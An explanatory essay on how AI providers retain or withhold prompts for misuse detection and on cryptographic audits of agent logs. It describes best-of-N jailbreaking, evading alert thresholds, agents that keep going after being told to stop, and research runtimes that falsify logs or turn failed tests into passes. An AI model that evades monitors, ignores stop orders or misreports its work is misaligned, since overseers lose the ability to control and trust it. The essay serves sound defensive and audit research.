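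Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines zero data retention as an arrangement under which the company does not store prompts or responses "at rest" after returning the answer. Text is at rest when it is in lasting storage, such as a disk, rather than only in the memory of the computer processing it. The provider can still check the text before discarding it.

Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for customers with this arrangement, and if its systems flag a session, it may keep the text for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that staff can review them and make the reports US law requires.

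Other exceptions matter more for agents than for chatbots, because many agent features need storage to work. Anthropic keeps transcripts from its Managed Agents service until the customer deletes them, batch jobs for 29 days, and data from its code-execution tool for up to 30 days. The wholesaler's runtime sends ordinary requests from the wholesaler's own machines, so zero retention would cover them. But if a programmer moved the reminders to the batch service, Anthropic would store them. The API does not block features that zero retention doesn't cover, so the wholesaler would see no error message.

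### What a check on one request misses

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for a break-in.

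Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are five times as likely as honest users to ask each question of this kind. If the questions are independent evidence, then after k of them

odds that the account belongs to an attacker = 5^k / 9,999

One question gives a probability of 0.05%, which is too low to act on, but six questions together give 61%. A provider that judges the six requests separately gets 0.05% each time and never raises an alert. Six real questions would be weaker evidence than this, because an honest security tester who asks one of them will probably ask the others too.

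Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 succeeds. A filter that keeps no record of earlier attempts can't take them into account when it checks a new one.

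Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing something. The least intrusive record would be a list of classifier results for each account, which Anthropic already keeps. This list would probably expose the 300 jailbreak attempts if the filter gave most of them a high score. It would not reveal that six harmless-looking questions concerned the same company, because the company's name is in the text. If last week's text no longer existed, no one could run a better classifier on it either. The three arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2026 therefore all keep text somewhere for a time.

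### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew zero retention from its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it later applied the same rule to their 5.1 versions. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos with additional safeguards. Customers with zero retention can still use Anthropic's other models on the old terms. To use these ones, they have to turn on retention for a particular workspace, or the API rejects the request. The rule then works as follows:

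1. Anthropic stores the prompts and outputs for 30 days. If the customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the text stays in that company's cloud.
2. Automated systems analyse many requests together.
3. If they flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can read it. Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot suppress or change. By default, none of its staff can read the text.
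4. After 30 days, the system deletes the text unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Keeping content for 30 days would preserve a complete record of some of the misuse that Anthropic has described, such as the attackers' use of a company's stolen API key for about three weeks. But if Anthropic had deleted its own test transcripts after 30 days, the evidence of the April break-ins would have been gone before anyone searched for it in July.

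Anthropic expected to lose business over the rule. In a risk report quoted by The Next Web, it predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that the damage to its business would be worse if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not follow. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a system that checks related interactions together without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text:

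1. The customer sets up storage that it controls, and the text of its requests stays there.
2. OpenAI's automated systems read the text of related interactions and look for patterns, including an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop.
3. If they find a risk, the customer gets a full alert. OpenAI gets only the category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to take action, such as restricting the account. The customer investigates with its own records and can choose to share text with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

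OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. By early November, its developer documentation listed the system as an option for zero-retention customers and referred them to the white paper and a set-up guide.

The August preview also described a version in which OpenAI would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The documentation now includes Private Retention, under which OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law". If only the customer had the keys, OpenAI could not read these logs by itself, even under a legal order. The exception suggests that OpenAI either can decrypt them in some circumstances or would need the customer's help.

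OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, and so start keeping their text, with written notice in advance. It can move a customer to Private Retention or, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, to Safety Retention, which lets its staff read whatever its classifiers flag.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September Anthropic announced a system of its own that leaves the text with the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that it consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The public beta opened on 23 November. If the wholesaler joined it, the clerk's session would go through these steps:

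1. The runtime sends its four requests, and Anthropic's usual safeguards check each one separately.
2. The system writes encrypted records to the wholesaler's own cloud storage. They can include the prompts, the responses and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic and the cloud company keep no copy after the transfer.
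3. Anthropic's software scans the stored records for signs of serious misuse. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs this software. The Bloomberg reporter Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, describes occasional 15-minute scans.
4. If the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" for the wholesaler, with the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or responses. Anthropic also gets an alert, without access to the text.
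5. The wholesaler's security staff investigate and report back to Anthropic.

The clerk's session would probably not lead to a Safety Case. Anthropic designed the scans to find threats such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen credentials, and agents that break into systems on their own. The wholesaler would still need its own rule about unfamiliar bank accounts.

The customer would also need its own readable logs. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts, while Exame reports that the team cannot read the stored safety records directly, even though the customer holds the encryption keys. Both reports can be true if the team uses the identifiers to find the same sessions in the company's own logs. In that case, a company that kept no logs could get an alert but have no transcript to review.

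The new system does not end the 30-day requirement. Customers must still keep the text for 30 days, but they can now do so in their own cloud accounts. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer that chooses only one of them does not get the full arrangement in this table:

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
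|---|---|---|---|
| State in late November 2026 | In force since 9 June | Available to approved customers | Public beta; Microsoft's cloud to follow |
| Where the content is stored | With Anthropic, or in Amazon's or Google's cloud | In storage the customer controls | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company; eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
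| What automated systems read | Prompts and outputs across many requests | Prompts and responses from related interactions | Prompts, responses and reasoning from recent traffic |
| What an alert contains | A flag that lets approved reviewers open the text | For OpenAI, a category and severity; for the customer, full details | Harm category, case status and transcript identifiers |
| Who investigates | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic |
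| Main exceptions | Flagged text and legal duties; some customers have zero retention | Possible child abuse images; features that need storage; customers moved to another arrangement | Batch jobs, uploaded files and Managed Agents sessions |

### Who should hold the evidence?

The best argument for letting the provider keep the text is that the customer may be the attacker. The espionage group that used Claude to attack about fifty organisations had its own accounts. If Anthropic had sent a Safety Case to those accounts, it would have warned the spies, and only they could have read the transcripts.

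Anthropic and OpenAI would still get their own alerts, but they would have to decide, without reading anything, whether to close an account. This would be risky if most alerts were false, as they were in the earlier example. A provider could ask the customer to share the text, but it could not treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, because a law firm might have to refuse to protect its clients.

Both companies limit this problem by offering these arrangements only to customers they consider eligible. A large bank is unlikely to be a front for spies, and its security staff have good reason to stop an employee who misuses an agent. This defence weakens as the companies admit more customers. It also depends on the investigators being independent of the people they investigate. The wholesaler's security staff would be independent if they were examining the clerk's sessions, but not if their own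 head had diverted the payments.

The customer can often investigate a stolen key better than the provider can. A provider may notice 30,000 unusual requests, but the wholesaler can check whether its own systems sent them. The same is true of many false alerts. The manager who investigated account 9035 needed the payroll records, which no reviewer at Anthropic would have had. A company that has hired someone to test its security can quickly dismiss an alert about a network scan.

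However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Gogia makes the same criticism of OpenAI's system, saying that it moves the burden of investigation without removing it. Large banks already have teams for this, but the wholesaler may not. The workload is hard to predict because neither company's announcement gave a false-alert rate, though scans for cyberattacks should flag far fewer sessions at a wholesaler than a rule about bank accounts would.

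Customers' strongest objection to providers keeping their content is that it may conflict with their duties to other people. Anthropic heard from customers with strict rules about who may see privileged legal material, information that could move markets, or drug safety reports. Anthropic logs access and lets only a small group of reviewers read the text, but each reviewer is still an outsider. Storage alone can also be a problem, because a business that gives its data to another company may have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts.

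Anthropic largely accepted this objection. It had argued that it could not detect some attacks without stored text, but it also gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. Perhaps it thought these customers were unlikely to attack anyone, or it did not want to lose them. Either way, it did not consider 30 days of logs essential for every customer.

Attacks spread across several customers are harder to detect if each customer holds its own text. Suppose an attacker steals keys from forty companies and sends a fortieth of the work through each. Each store might contain too little to raise an alert. If the provider held all the text, its software could detect that requests from forty accounts mentioned the same target. With separate stores, the provider could compare the categories and times of any alerts, but not the names in the text. The software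 could in principle compare the stores without showing them to anyone, but then one customer's confidential text would affect whether another customer got an alert. Many of the companies that asked for separate storage would presumably object.

### When a court wants the logs

A court can also override a provider's promise to delete text after 30 days. In the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended in late September. In November the judge ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

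The people who wrote these conversations were not parties to the case and had no reason to expect that a dispute over newspaper articles would affect whether OpenAI deleted their chats. Removing names reduces the harm, but a combination of details, such as an unusual job and a small town, can still identify someone.

OpenAI said that the preservation order did not affect API customers with zero retention, because it had no stored text of theirs to preserve. Zero retention therefore has a practical advantage over a 30-day log, even one that the provider protects perfectly against hackers, because a court can order the provider to stop deleting the log.

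Customer-held storage offers only part of this protection. Someone who sued OpenAI or Anthropic would have to seek the text from each customer, who would know about the demand and could contest it. But someone who sued the wholesaler could demand its stored records. Under ordinary zero retention, the provider would have no copy, and the wholesaler might not have kept one either. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the wholesaler always has 30 days of encrypted records, and the parties to a lawsuit would dispute what it can be made to decrypt.

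### The Dragos test

Customers usually have to trust a provider's promise to delete their text. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, tested such promises with canaries, which are fake secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services from July to November 2026. The prompts contained web links, passwords and Amazon cloud access keys. Each secret appeared in only one request, so if anyone used it, the team knew which request had leaked.

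The prompts travelled along about 2,000 routes. Many businesses buy access to a model through a router instead of directly from the company that made it. A router forwards each request to one of many hosting companies, sometimes through a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets the work. Every company along the way can read the prompt. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that one router was forwarding requests to an undisclosed marketplace, and that several hundred routes passed through a system the researchers could not identify. McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells software that detects exposed secrets, so it has an interest in the problem, but the Dragos team did the research.

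The researchers found signs of break-ins at at least three hosting companies, none of which knew until the researchers told them. Attackers stole a couple of hundred of the fake Amazon keys, tried some within hours, and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's services. The stolen keys came from about one in 10,000 prompts, but this average is a poor guide to any one customer's risk, which depended heavily on the route.

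Some of the stolen prompts had never reached a model, because the hosting company had rejected the requests. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, Moore concluded that the attackers were copying data where it entered the company's systems. Zero retention cannot prevent this, because an intruder could copy prompts as they arrived even if the company deleted every one on time.

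Zero retention does limit how much past data an intruder can take. The wholesaler sends about 13,000 requests a day. An intruder with full access to the provider's systems for one day would get that day's requests, plus about 400,000 earlier ones if the provider kept a 30-day log. Over four months, the intruder would copy about 1.6 million requests as they arrived, and the log would add only a quarter more. Deletion therefore protects customers best when the provider discovers a break-in quickly.

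Privacy settings evidently gave little protection to requests sent to one Chinese AI laboratory's models. The laboratory's systems opened the secret links from more than half of all requests sent between July and October, and from about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The higher share does not show that the settings made matters worse, since marked and unmarked requests may have taken different routes.

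McDaniel reports that automated programs came back for links two or three days after the original request. A system could open a link without storing anything while it was processing a request, but somebody must have kept these links in the meantime. Techno-Science's *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von Unbekannten ausgenutzt* describes one link that someone in China opened 24 days after the original request.

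OpenRouter, a large router, responded by dropping three hosting companies, which it did not name. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that it also stopped treating 125 endpoints (the addresses it sends requests to) as zero-retention services until they pass new checks, in some cases only as a precaution. OpenRouter is also adopting the canary method to check where its requests go.

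These failures involved hosting companies, resellers and the Chinese laboratory, so they are not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic breaks its own promises. Moore recommends buying directly from a major provider if a business cannot run a model itself. The canary method can expose a false promise of zero retention, but an untouched canary would not prove that a provider had deleted the prompt, because the provider might have stored it securely and never used it.

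Preventing the provider from reading the text would be a stronger protection. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its computers process them. An intruder who copied requests on arrival would presumably get only encrypted text. Any safety check would have to run inside the same protected system, where OpenAI's staff could not see it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. OpenAI would have to update its detector as attackers changed their methods, but a new version could send OpenAI more than a category and a severity, and customers would need some way to check that it did not.

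## If content stays withheld until an alert, can audits still detect misreporting?

Audits cannot detect misreporting if only an alert can open a record. To detect widespread misreporting, the auditor has to open a small random sample regardless of alerts, and someone other than the reporting party has to count the events. More than 99% of the content can stay sealed.

Each party in the clerk's session could misreport to a different audience:

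| Who reports | To whom | A possible false report | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk | The wholesaler | All three reminders used the usual account | The wholesaler, from its agent's log |
| The wholesaler | The provider, an auditor or a regulator | No reminder this month used an unapproved account | The email service, the bank and the customers |
| The provider | Its customers or a regulator | It deleted every prompt on time | Hardly anyone, unless a secret from a deleted prompt turns up in use |

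Suppose the wholesaler has promised to tell an outside auditor, yes or no, whether the agent in each session asked anyone to pay into an account not on the approved list. The text of the sessions stays on the wholesaler's computers. The right answer for the clerk's session is yes, but a manager who wants to avoid trouble may prefer to answer no.

### What an alert leaves sealed

If the wholesaler's own classifier decides when the auditor may read a session, the manager can easily keep the clerk's session from the auditor by raising the alert threshold. The session scored 0.8, so if the manager raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the auditor gets no alert, just as in a month when nothing went wrong. Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, that if an auditor would read the same records in two possible histories, and a claim is true in one and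 false in the other, no sound rule can settle the claim from those records.

The commercial systems of 2026 avoid this weakness because software from the provider or a cloud company raises the alert. But everything below the alert threshold stays sealed, including anything the wholesaler has misreported. The alerts are also designed to detect danger, and a false report may not involve any. If the wholesaler claimed that a manager had approved 60,000 emails that nobody had looked at, every email could be harmless and no alert would follow. Someone would have to compare the report with the record to find the false claim.

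Apple once planned a system that would have used cryptography to keep content sealed until the number of matches reached a threshold. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with fingerprints of known child abuse images. The phone would attach an encrypted voucher to each photo, and each matching photo's voucher would give Apple one share of a decryption key. After about 30 matches, Apple would have enough shares to open the matching vouchers and have its staff check them.

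With a threshold of two, each share is a point on a straight line, and the secret key is where the line meets the vertical axis. If the key is 5, the line could be y = 5 + 3x. The first match reveals the point (1, 8), which doesn't determine the key because many lines pass through it. The second match reveals (2, 11), and only one line passes through both points, so the key can be calculated. For a threshold of 30, the line is replaced by a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

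Apple paused the plan within weeks, after critics objected that governments could demand searches for other material, and dropped it in December 2022. A similar design for agents would protect dishonest users as well as honest ones. With a threshold of 30, the clerk could divert 29 payments, worth 35,960, before anyone could read the content. Apple's plan also had the phone calculate the fingerprints, so the result depended on users not tampering with the software that checked them.

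### Committing to a record without revealing it

The auditor needs a way to stop the wholesaler from rewriting a session after learning that the auditor will read it. A commitment does this. When the runtime finishes a record m, it picks a long random number r and calculates

c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The wholesaler sends c to the auditor and keeps r and m. To open the record later, it hands over both, and the auditor recalculates c. The wholesaler has no practical way to find a different record that gives the same c, and the auditor cannot work out m from c. Without the random number, short content would be easy to guess. If a record held only a four-digit account number, the auditor could hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matched.

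Facebook already uses commitments to let people report abusive messages that the company cannot read. The method is called message franking, and *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) describes it as the first attempt at cryptographically verifiable abuse reports. The sender's app commits to each message, and Facebook stamps the commitment as it passes, without seeing the text. If the recipient reports the message, Facebook receives the text and checks it against the stamped commitment.

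*SoK* (2023), a survey of moderation in encrypted services, describes two guarantees. Sender binding means the recipient's app rejects any message that would later fail Facebook's check. Receiver binding prevents a recipient from inventing a message and blaming the sender.

According to *Outside Looking In* (2022), franking does not break the promise of encryption, because one of the people in the conversation chooses to reveal the message. Franking works well when the victim has a copy of the message. If the email service stamped each outgoing message with a commitment to its contents, customer 208 could prove that it had received a reminder with account 9035 in it. But the customer never saw the clerk's instruction, and the clerk is unlikely to report it.

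Franking has weaknesses that matter for agents too. The schemes that *Transcript Franking* reviews verify only individual messages, so a reporter could omit messages that give the reported ones context. An agent's commitment should therefore cover the whole session. *SoK* (2022), an earlier survey, describes an attack that made reports of abusive attachments fail. The commitment should include files and tool results as well as messages.

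### The audit, step by step

1. **Agree on the question.** Before anyone looks at a record, the wholesaler and the auditor write down the rule and its version, the sessions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and how the auditor will decide. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable only when all of these are fixed and the auditor can obtain the records.
2. **Commit.** At the end of each session, the runtime sends the auditor a commitment to the record, along with the wholesaler's yes-or-no answer. At 32 bytes each, 100,000 commitments take up 3.2 megabytes. If the answers came later, the wholesaler could tell the truth only about the sessions it knew the auditor would open.
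3. **Reconcile the count.** The runtime also reports how many requests each session sent to the provider. The total should equal the number on the provider's bill, 400,000.
4. **Draw the sample.** After the month's commitments are in, the wholesaler and the auditor each choose a secret number, exchange commitments to their numbers, and then reveal them. If the numbers are 61,204 and 83,117, they add up to 144,321, and the last five digits select session 44,321. A public formula uses the same total to select the other 299. Neither side can steer the draw, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. A side that refuses to reveal its number fails the audit.
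5. **Open.** The wholesaler hands over the 300 records and their random numbers, and the auditor checks them against the commitments.
6. **Compare.** The auditor compares each record with the wholesaler's answer and, where it can, with the email service's copy.

Reading 300 sessions takes about 25 hours and leaves 99.7% of them sealed. If the auditor recognises every false answer it opens, the detection formula gives these chances:

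| False answers among 100,000 | Chance that 300 openings find at least one | Openings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | About 2,950 |
| 10 | 3% | About 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

The audit is therefore likely to find widespread misreporting but will probably miss a handful of false answers. To have a good chance of finding at least one of ten false answers, the auditor would have to open a quarter of the sessions and spend more than 2,100 hours reading them. With that many sessions open, the content would hardly be withheld. Alerts and complaints are better for finding a single diverted payment. The random sample tests what the wholesaler has reported about all the sessions that led to neither an alert nor a complaint.

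### Sessions without a commitment

The wholesaler could make no commitment for 1,000 awkward sessions. The auditor would then find nothing wrong in the sample, however many records it opened. But the bill would reveal the omission, because it would show 400,000 requests while the 99,000 committed sessions accounted for only 396,000.

A matching total is not enough, because the wholesaler could invent 1,000 harmless sessions to make up the difference. The auditor should match individual requests instead. The provider can give each request an identifier and keep a list of identifiers without keeping any text. The auditor then checks that every identifier on the list appears in a committed session, to find omitted requests, and that every request in a committed session appears on the list, to find invented ones. Zhao and colleagues recommend this kind of two-way comparison.

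An unmatched event does not prove that the agent's log is false. Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the mail gateway recorded one more email than the log, but a person might have sent the extra email from the same account. They would reserve judgment until another record showed who sent it.

A shortfall can also be accidental. In tests reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. If the wholesaler's recorder lost even 1% of requests this way, the gap would be as large as if 1,000 sessions had been hidden. The auditor should not assume every gap is deliberate, but it should insist on a reliable recorder before accepting a count with gaps as evidence.

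The bill also covers only one provider. The clerk could use another company's model, or send the false reminder from a script with no model at all. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes counting events at the service that receives the agent's call. That service signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. For the clerk's session, the email service would issue three receipts. In tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, and each one was 467 bytes. An auditor with a hash of the agent's access token could count the receipts without reading them.

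This would work only if services took part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A service could also collude with the operator. The company running the public log could return ten receipts when it held twenty, and all ten would still pass every check.

### Records that were false from the start

A commitment locks in whatever the runtime wrote, true or false. If the runtime had recorded account 4471 but sent 9035, the opened record would match the wholesaler's false answer.

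In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents. They made one runtime falsify its own log as it worked, omitting a model reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs. They also kept a second log, which the runtime could not alter, of the traffic between the runtime and the model. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsehoods.

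In a harder test, the researchers fixed the rules for comparison before the records existed. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also found a fault nobody had planted, in which SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left some of the model's tool calls out of its own log in 19 of 28 runs. The test covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so longer jobs could cause more trouble.

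A provider could keep the second log. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the harder test, and the copies matched the researchers' log byte for byte. Under zero retention, the provider would have no such copies, but it could give the customer a signed hash of each request and response. The auditor could then check an opened record against the signed hash.

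The provider's signature does not help if the runtime also gives the model false results. Dai and colleagues built a runtime that changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached either the model or the traffic log, so both received the same false result. A separate log of the programs running on the computer revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failed test to hide. In the wholesaler's case, the email service or the bank would have to supply this outside evidence.

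Without a second record to compare against, careful reading is an unreliable way to detect misreporting. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had changed them. One language model noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another noticed 85% but suspected 42% of the originals. Panels of three people noticed 37%. If the auditor recognised only 49% of the false answers it read, its chance of finding at least one of 1,000 false answers would fall from 95% to 77%.

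### Refusals and leaks

If 1,000 answers are false, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them. The wholesaler might open the other 297 and claim that a computer fault destroyed those three. Zhao and colleagues would leave the affected sessions undecided and report the lost records as a separate failure. That is a fair finding of fact, but the contract should penalize a missing record at least as heavily as a false answer, so that the wholesaler can't reduce its penalty by losing records.

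Some refusals are honest. A law firm may have to protect its clients. It can mark privileged sessions when it commits to them, and a reviewer bound by the same duty of confidence can then open any that are sampled. A company may also have destroyed the key to an old email to comply with privacy law. The auditor can plan for this by drawing the sample before any keys expire.

An auditor who leaks is harder to guard against. *Soei* (2026) examined the raw logs of one developer's coding agents and found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of 45 sessions. If the wholesaler's sessions were similar, opening 300 of them would expose such strings in more than 100, although sessions about payment reminders probably contain fewer passwords than coding sessions. Commitments can make a leak worse, because a record leaked with its random number can be proven genuine. The 2023 *SoK*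 survey describes a related problem with franking, where users can no longer deny to the moderator that they wrote a message.

The wholesaler can reduce the damage by committing to each field separately, so that the auditor can open the account number and the amount but leave the customer's name sealed. *Mandato* (2026) describes a log that commits to sensitive parts of a tool call in this way, and the flight recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues can disclose one event at a time. This is safer than deleting sensitive fields before committing. As *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out, after such deletions the log would commit to something other than what happened, and the auditor could not tell what was missing.

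Opening fewer fields also gives the auditor less evidence. The account number is enough to show that the answer for the clerk's session was false, but only the instruction shows that the clerk asked for that account.

### Hiding which records the auditor opens

The wholesaler could not lose just the three embarrassing records if it never learned which ones the auditor had requested. A technique called private information retrieval makes this possible. Suppose a database contains the values 4, 7, 2 and 9, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 in encrypted form. The database multiplies each by its own value and adds the results, without decrypting anything:

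4 × 0 + 7 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 9 × 0 = 2

The auditor decrypts the answer, and the owner of the database does not learn which value it supplied.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) applies this technique to a different kind of audit, one that tests whether a classifier gives favourable results equally often to two groups of people. A company that knows the test cases can cheat easily. With 400 cases split evenly between the groups, it can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. Under the protocol, the company must commit to its answers on a larger set of cases before the auditor secretly retrieves a sample. The auditor includes a few cases whose true answers it already knows and detects cheating if the company has changed any of those.

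In seven comparisons on three datasets, the estimated chance of detecting the cheating was often about twice as high as in an ordinary audit. With 50 known cases, it rose from 67.9% to 90.0% in the best comparison. In the worst comparison, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

Godinot and colleagues calculated these chances from a formula, and the gain depends on how cautious the cheating company is. Their figures correspond to a company that hides only half of its unfairness in the ordinary audit but all of it under the new protocol, to be safer against an unlucky sample. In the best comparison, the company changes 156 of 2,778 answers under the new protocol, twice the share it changes in the ordinary audit (39 of 1,389). If it accepted roughly an even chance of failing, it could change about 78 of the 2,778, the same share as in the ordinary audit,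 and the cheating would be no easier to detect.

Nobody has shown that these results carry over to agents' records. The wholesaler's commitments already prevent it from changing a record after the draw, so hiding the sample would mainly prevent selective refusals. It would also keep the wholesaler from learning that the auditor was interested in customer 208. But the wholesaler could no longer check that the auditor had followed the random draw, and a corrupt auditor could use all 300 openings to read about customers of interest to a competitor.

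### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For simple rules, it can replace the sample.

Suppose the rule is that no reminder may ask for more than 2,000. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, uses a type of commitment that allows arithmetic on hidden numbers. For an amount v and a random number r, the commitment is

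C = vG + rH

where G and H are fixed public points on a mathematical curve. Anyone can calculate 2,000G − C, which is a commitment to 2,000 − v. For the clerk's reminder of 1,240, the hidden difference is 760. The wholesaler proves that the difference is between zero and a fixed maximum, so the auditor learns that the amount is within the limit but not what it is.

A proof of this kind took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 millisecond to check on one ordinary processor core. At that speed, the wholesaler could prove 100,000 amounts in about ten minutes, and the auditor could check them all in under two. The auditor would detect even a single amount over the limit, whereas a sample of 300 would have a 0.3% chance of including it.

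However, the proof covers only the number inside the commitment. If the runtime committed to 1,240 and the email asked for 12,400, the proof would still pass. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limit than the resources the proofs require. The system also does not try to prove that a language model did its work correctly, so it could not show that a model had read the clerk's session properly and found nothing suspicious.

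*Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025) describes a working prototype that checks whether agents' messages follow agreed rules, for example to verify a bill, without revealing the messages. Proofs about an AI model itself are more demanding. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) weigh how demanding such proofs are against the assurance they give, and conclude that they suit on-demand audits.

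Some checks also need an answer from outside. To find out whether account 9035 belongs to the wholesaler, somebody has to ask the bank. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study checks that depend on an outside source (an "oracle"), such as a physician's judgement or a laboratory test. They prove that no method can verify every such check in zero knowledge, even if the verifier is allowed much more time than the original check took.

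The proof uses a large table of random bits that people can read only by asking the oracle about a particular row. The secret is the label of a row that contains only zeros. With 20 columns, the table has about a million rows, and each has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of being all zeros. A cheat can pick any row and act exactly as if it contained only zeros. The verifier can expose the cheat only by asking about that row, which requires knowing its label. A verifier that can catch cheats therefore also learns the secret from honest provers. In the same way, the auditor could not ask the bank about an account without knowing its number.

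Chiesa and colleagues show that debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, has the same limit. If both systems know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the judge and the other system may be able to work out the secret together, even if both follow the rules.

The problem can be solved if the oracle signs its answers. The bank would sign a statement that account 4471 belongs to the wholesaler. The wholesaler could then prove to the auditor that it had a signed statement for the account in its committed record, without revealing the account number. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every check of this kind, given a standard assumption about hash functions. The bank would still see each question, and the auditor would have to trust the bank to sign only true answers and protect its signing key.

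The impossibility result rules out only a method that works for all checks with an oracle, and the hard case is a table of independent random bits. Particular rules may still have private checks, and the result does not cover rules that need only the committed records.

### Secure hardware

An enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides its data even from the computer's owner and can certify which program it is running. The wholesaler could send all 100,000 records and answers to an enclave, where a language model would compare them and release only the number of mismatches. No person would read a session, and the check would cover rules too vague for a zero-knowledge proof.

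The model's mistakes would limit what the auditor could learn from that number. At the 1% false-positive rate from the earlier alert example, it would include about 1,000 false mismatches and ten real ones. Someone would have to open the flagged sessions to tell them apart, so the enclave would reduce human reading but not eliminate it.

The auditor would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the wholesaler would have to be sure that the approved program could release only the count. An enclave cannot check whether the records it receives are complete and true. Gopalakrishna tries to solve part of this problem by linking each zero-knowledge proof to a certificate from the enclave that read the value. So far, the tests of this link have used only a mock certification authority.

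Nobody appears to have published a field test of the whole audit on AI agents at work. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the closest trial, which did not involve agents. The non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to test a model inside an enclave. The set-up hid the institute's questions from Anthropic and the model from the institute, and the enclave certified that it had run only code that both had approved. The test took less than two hours, but it used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions.

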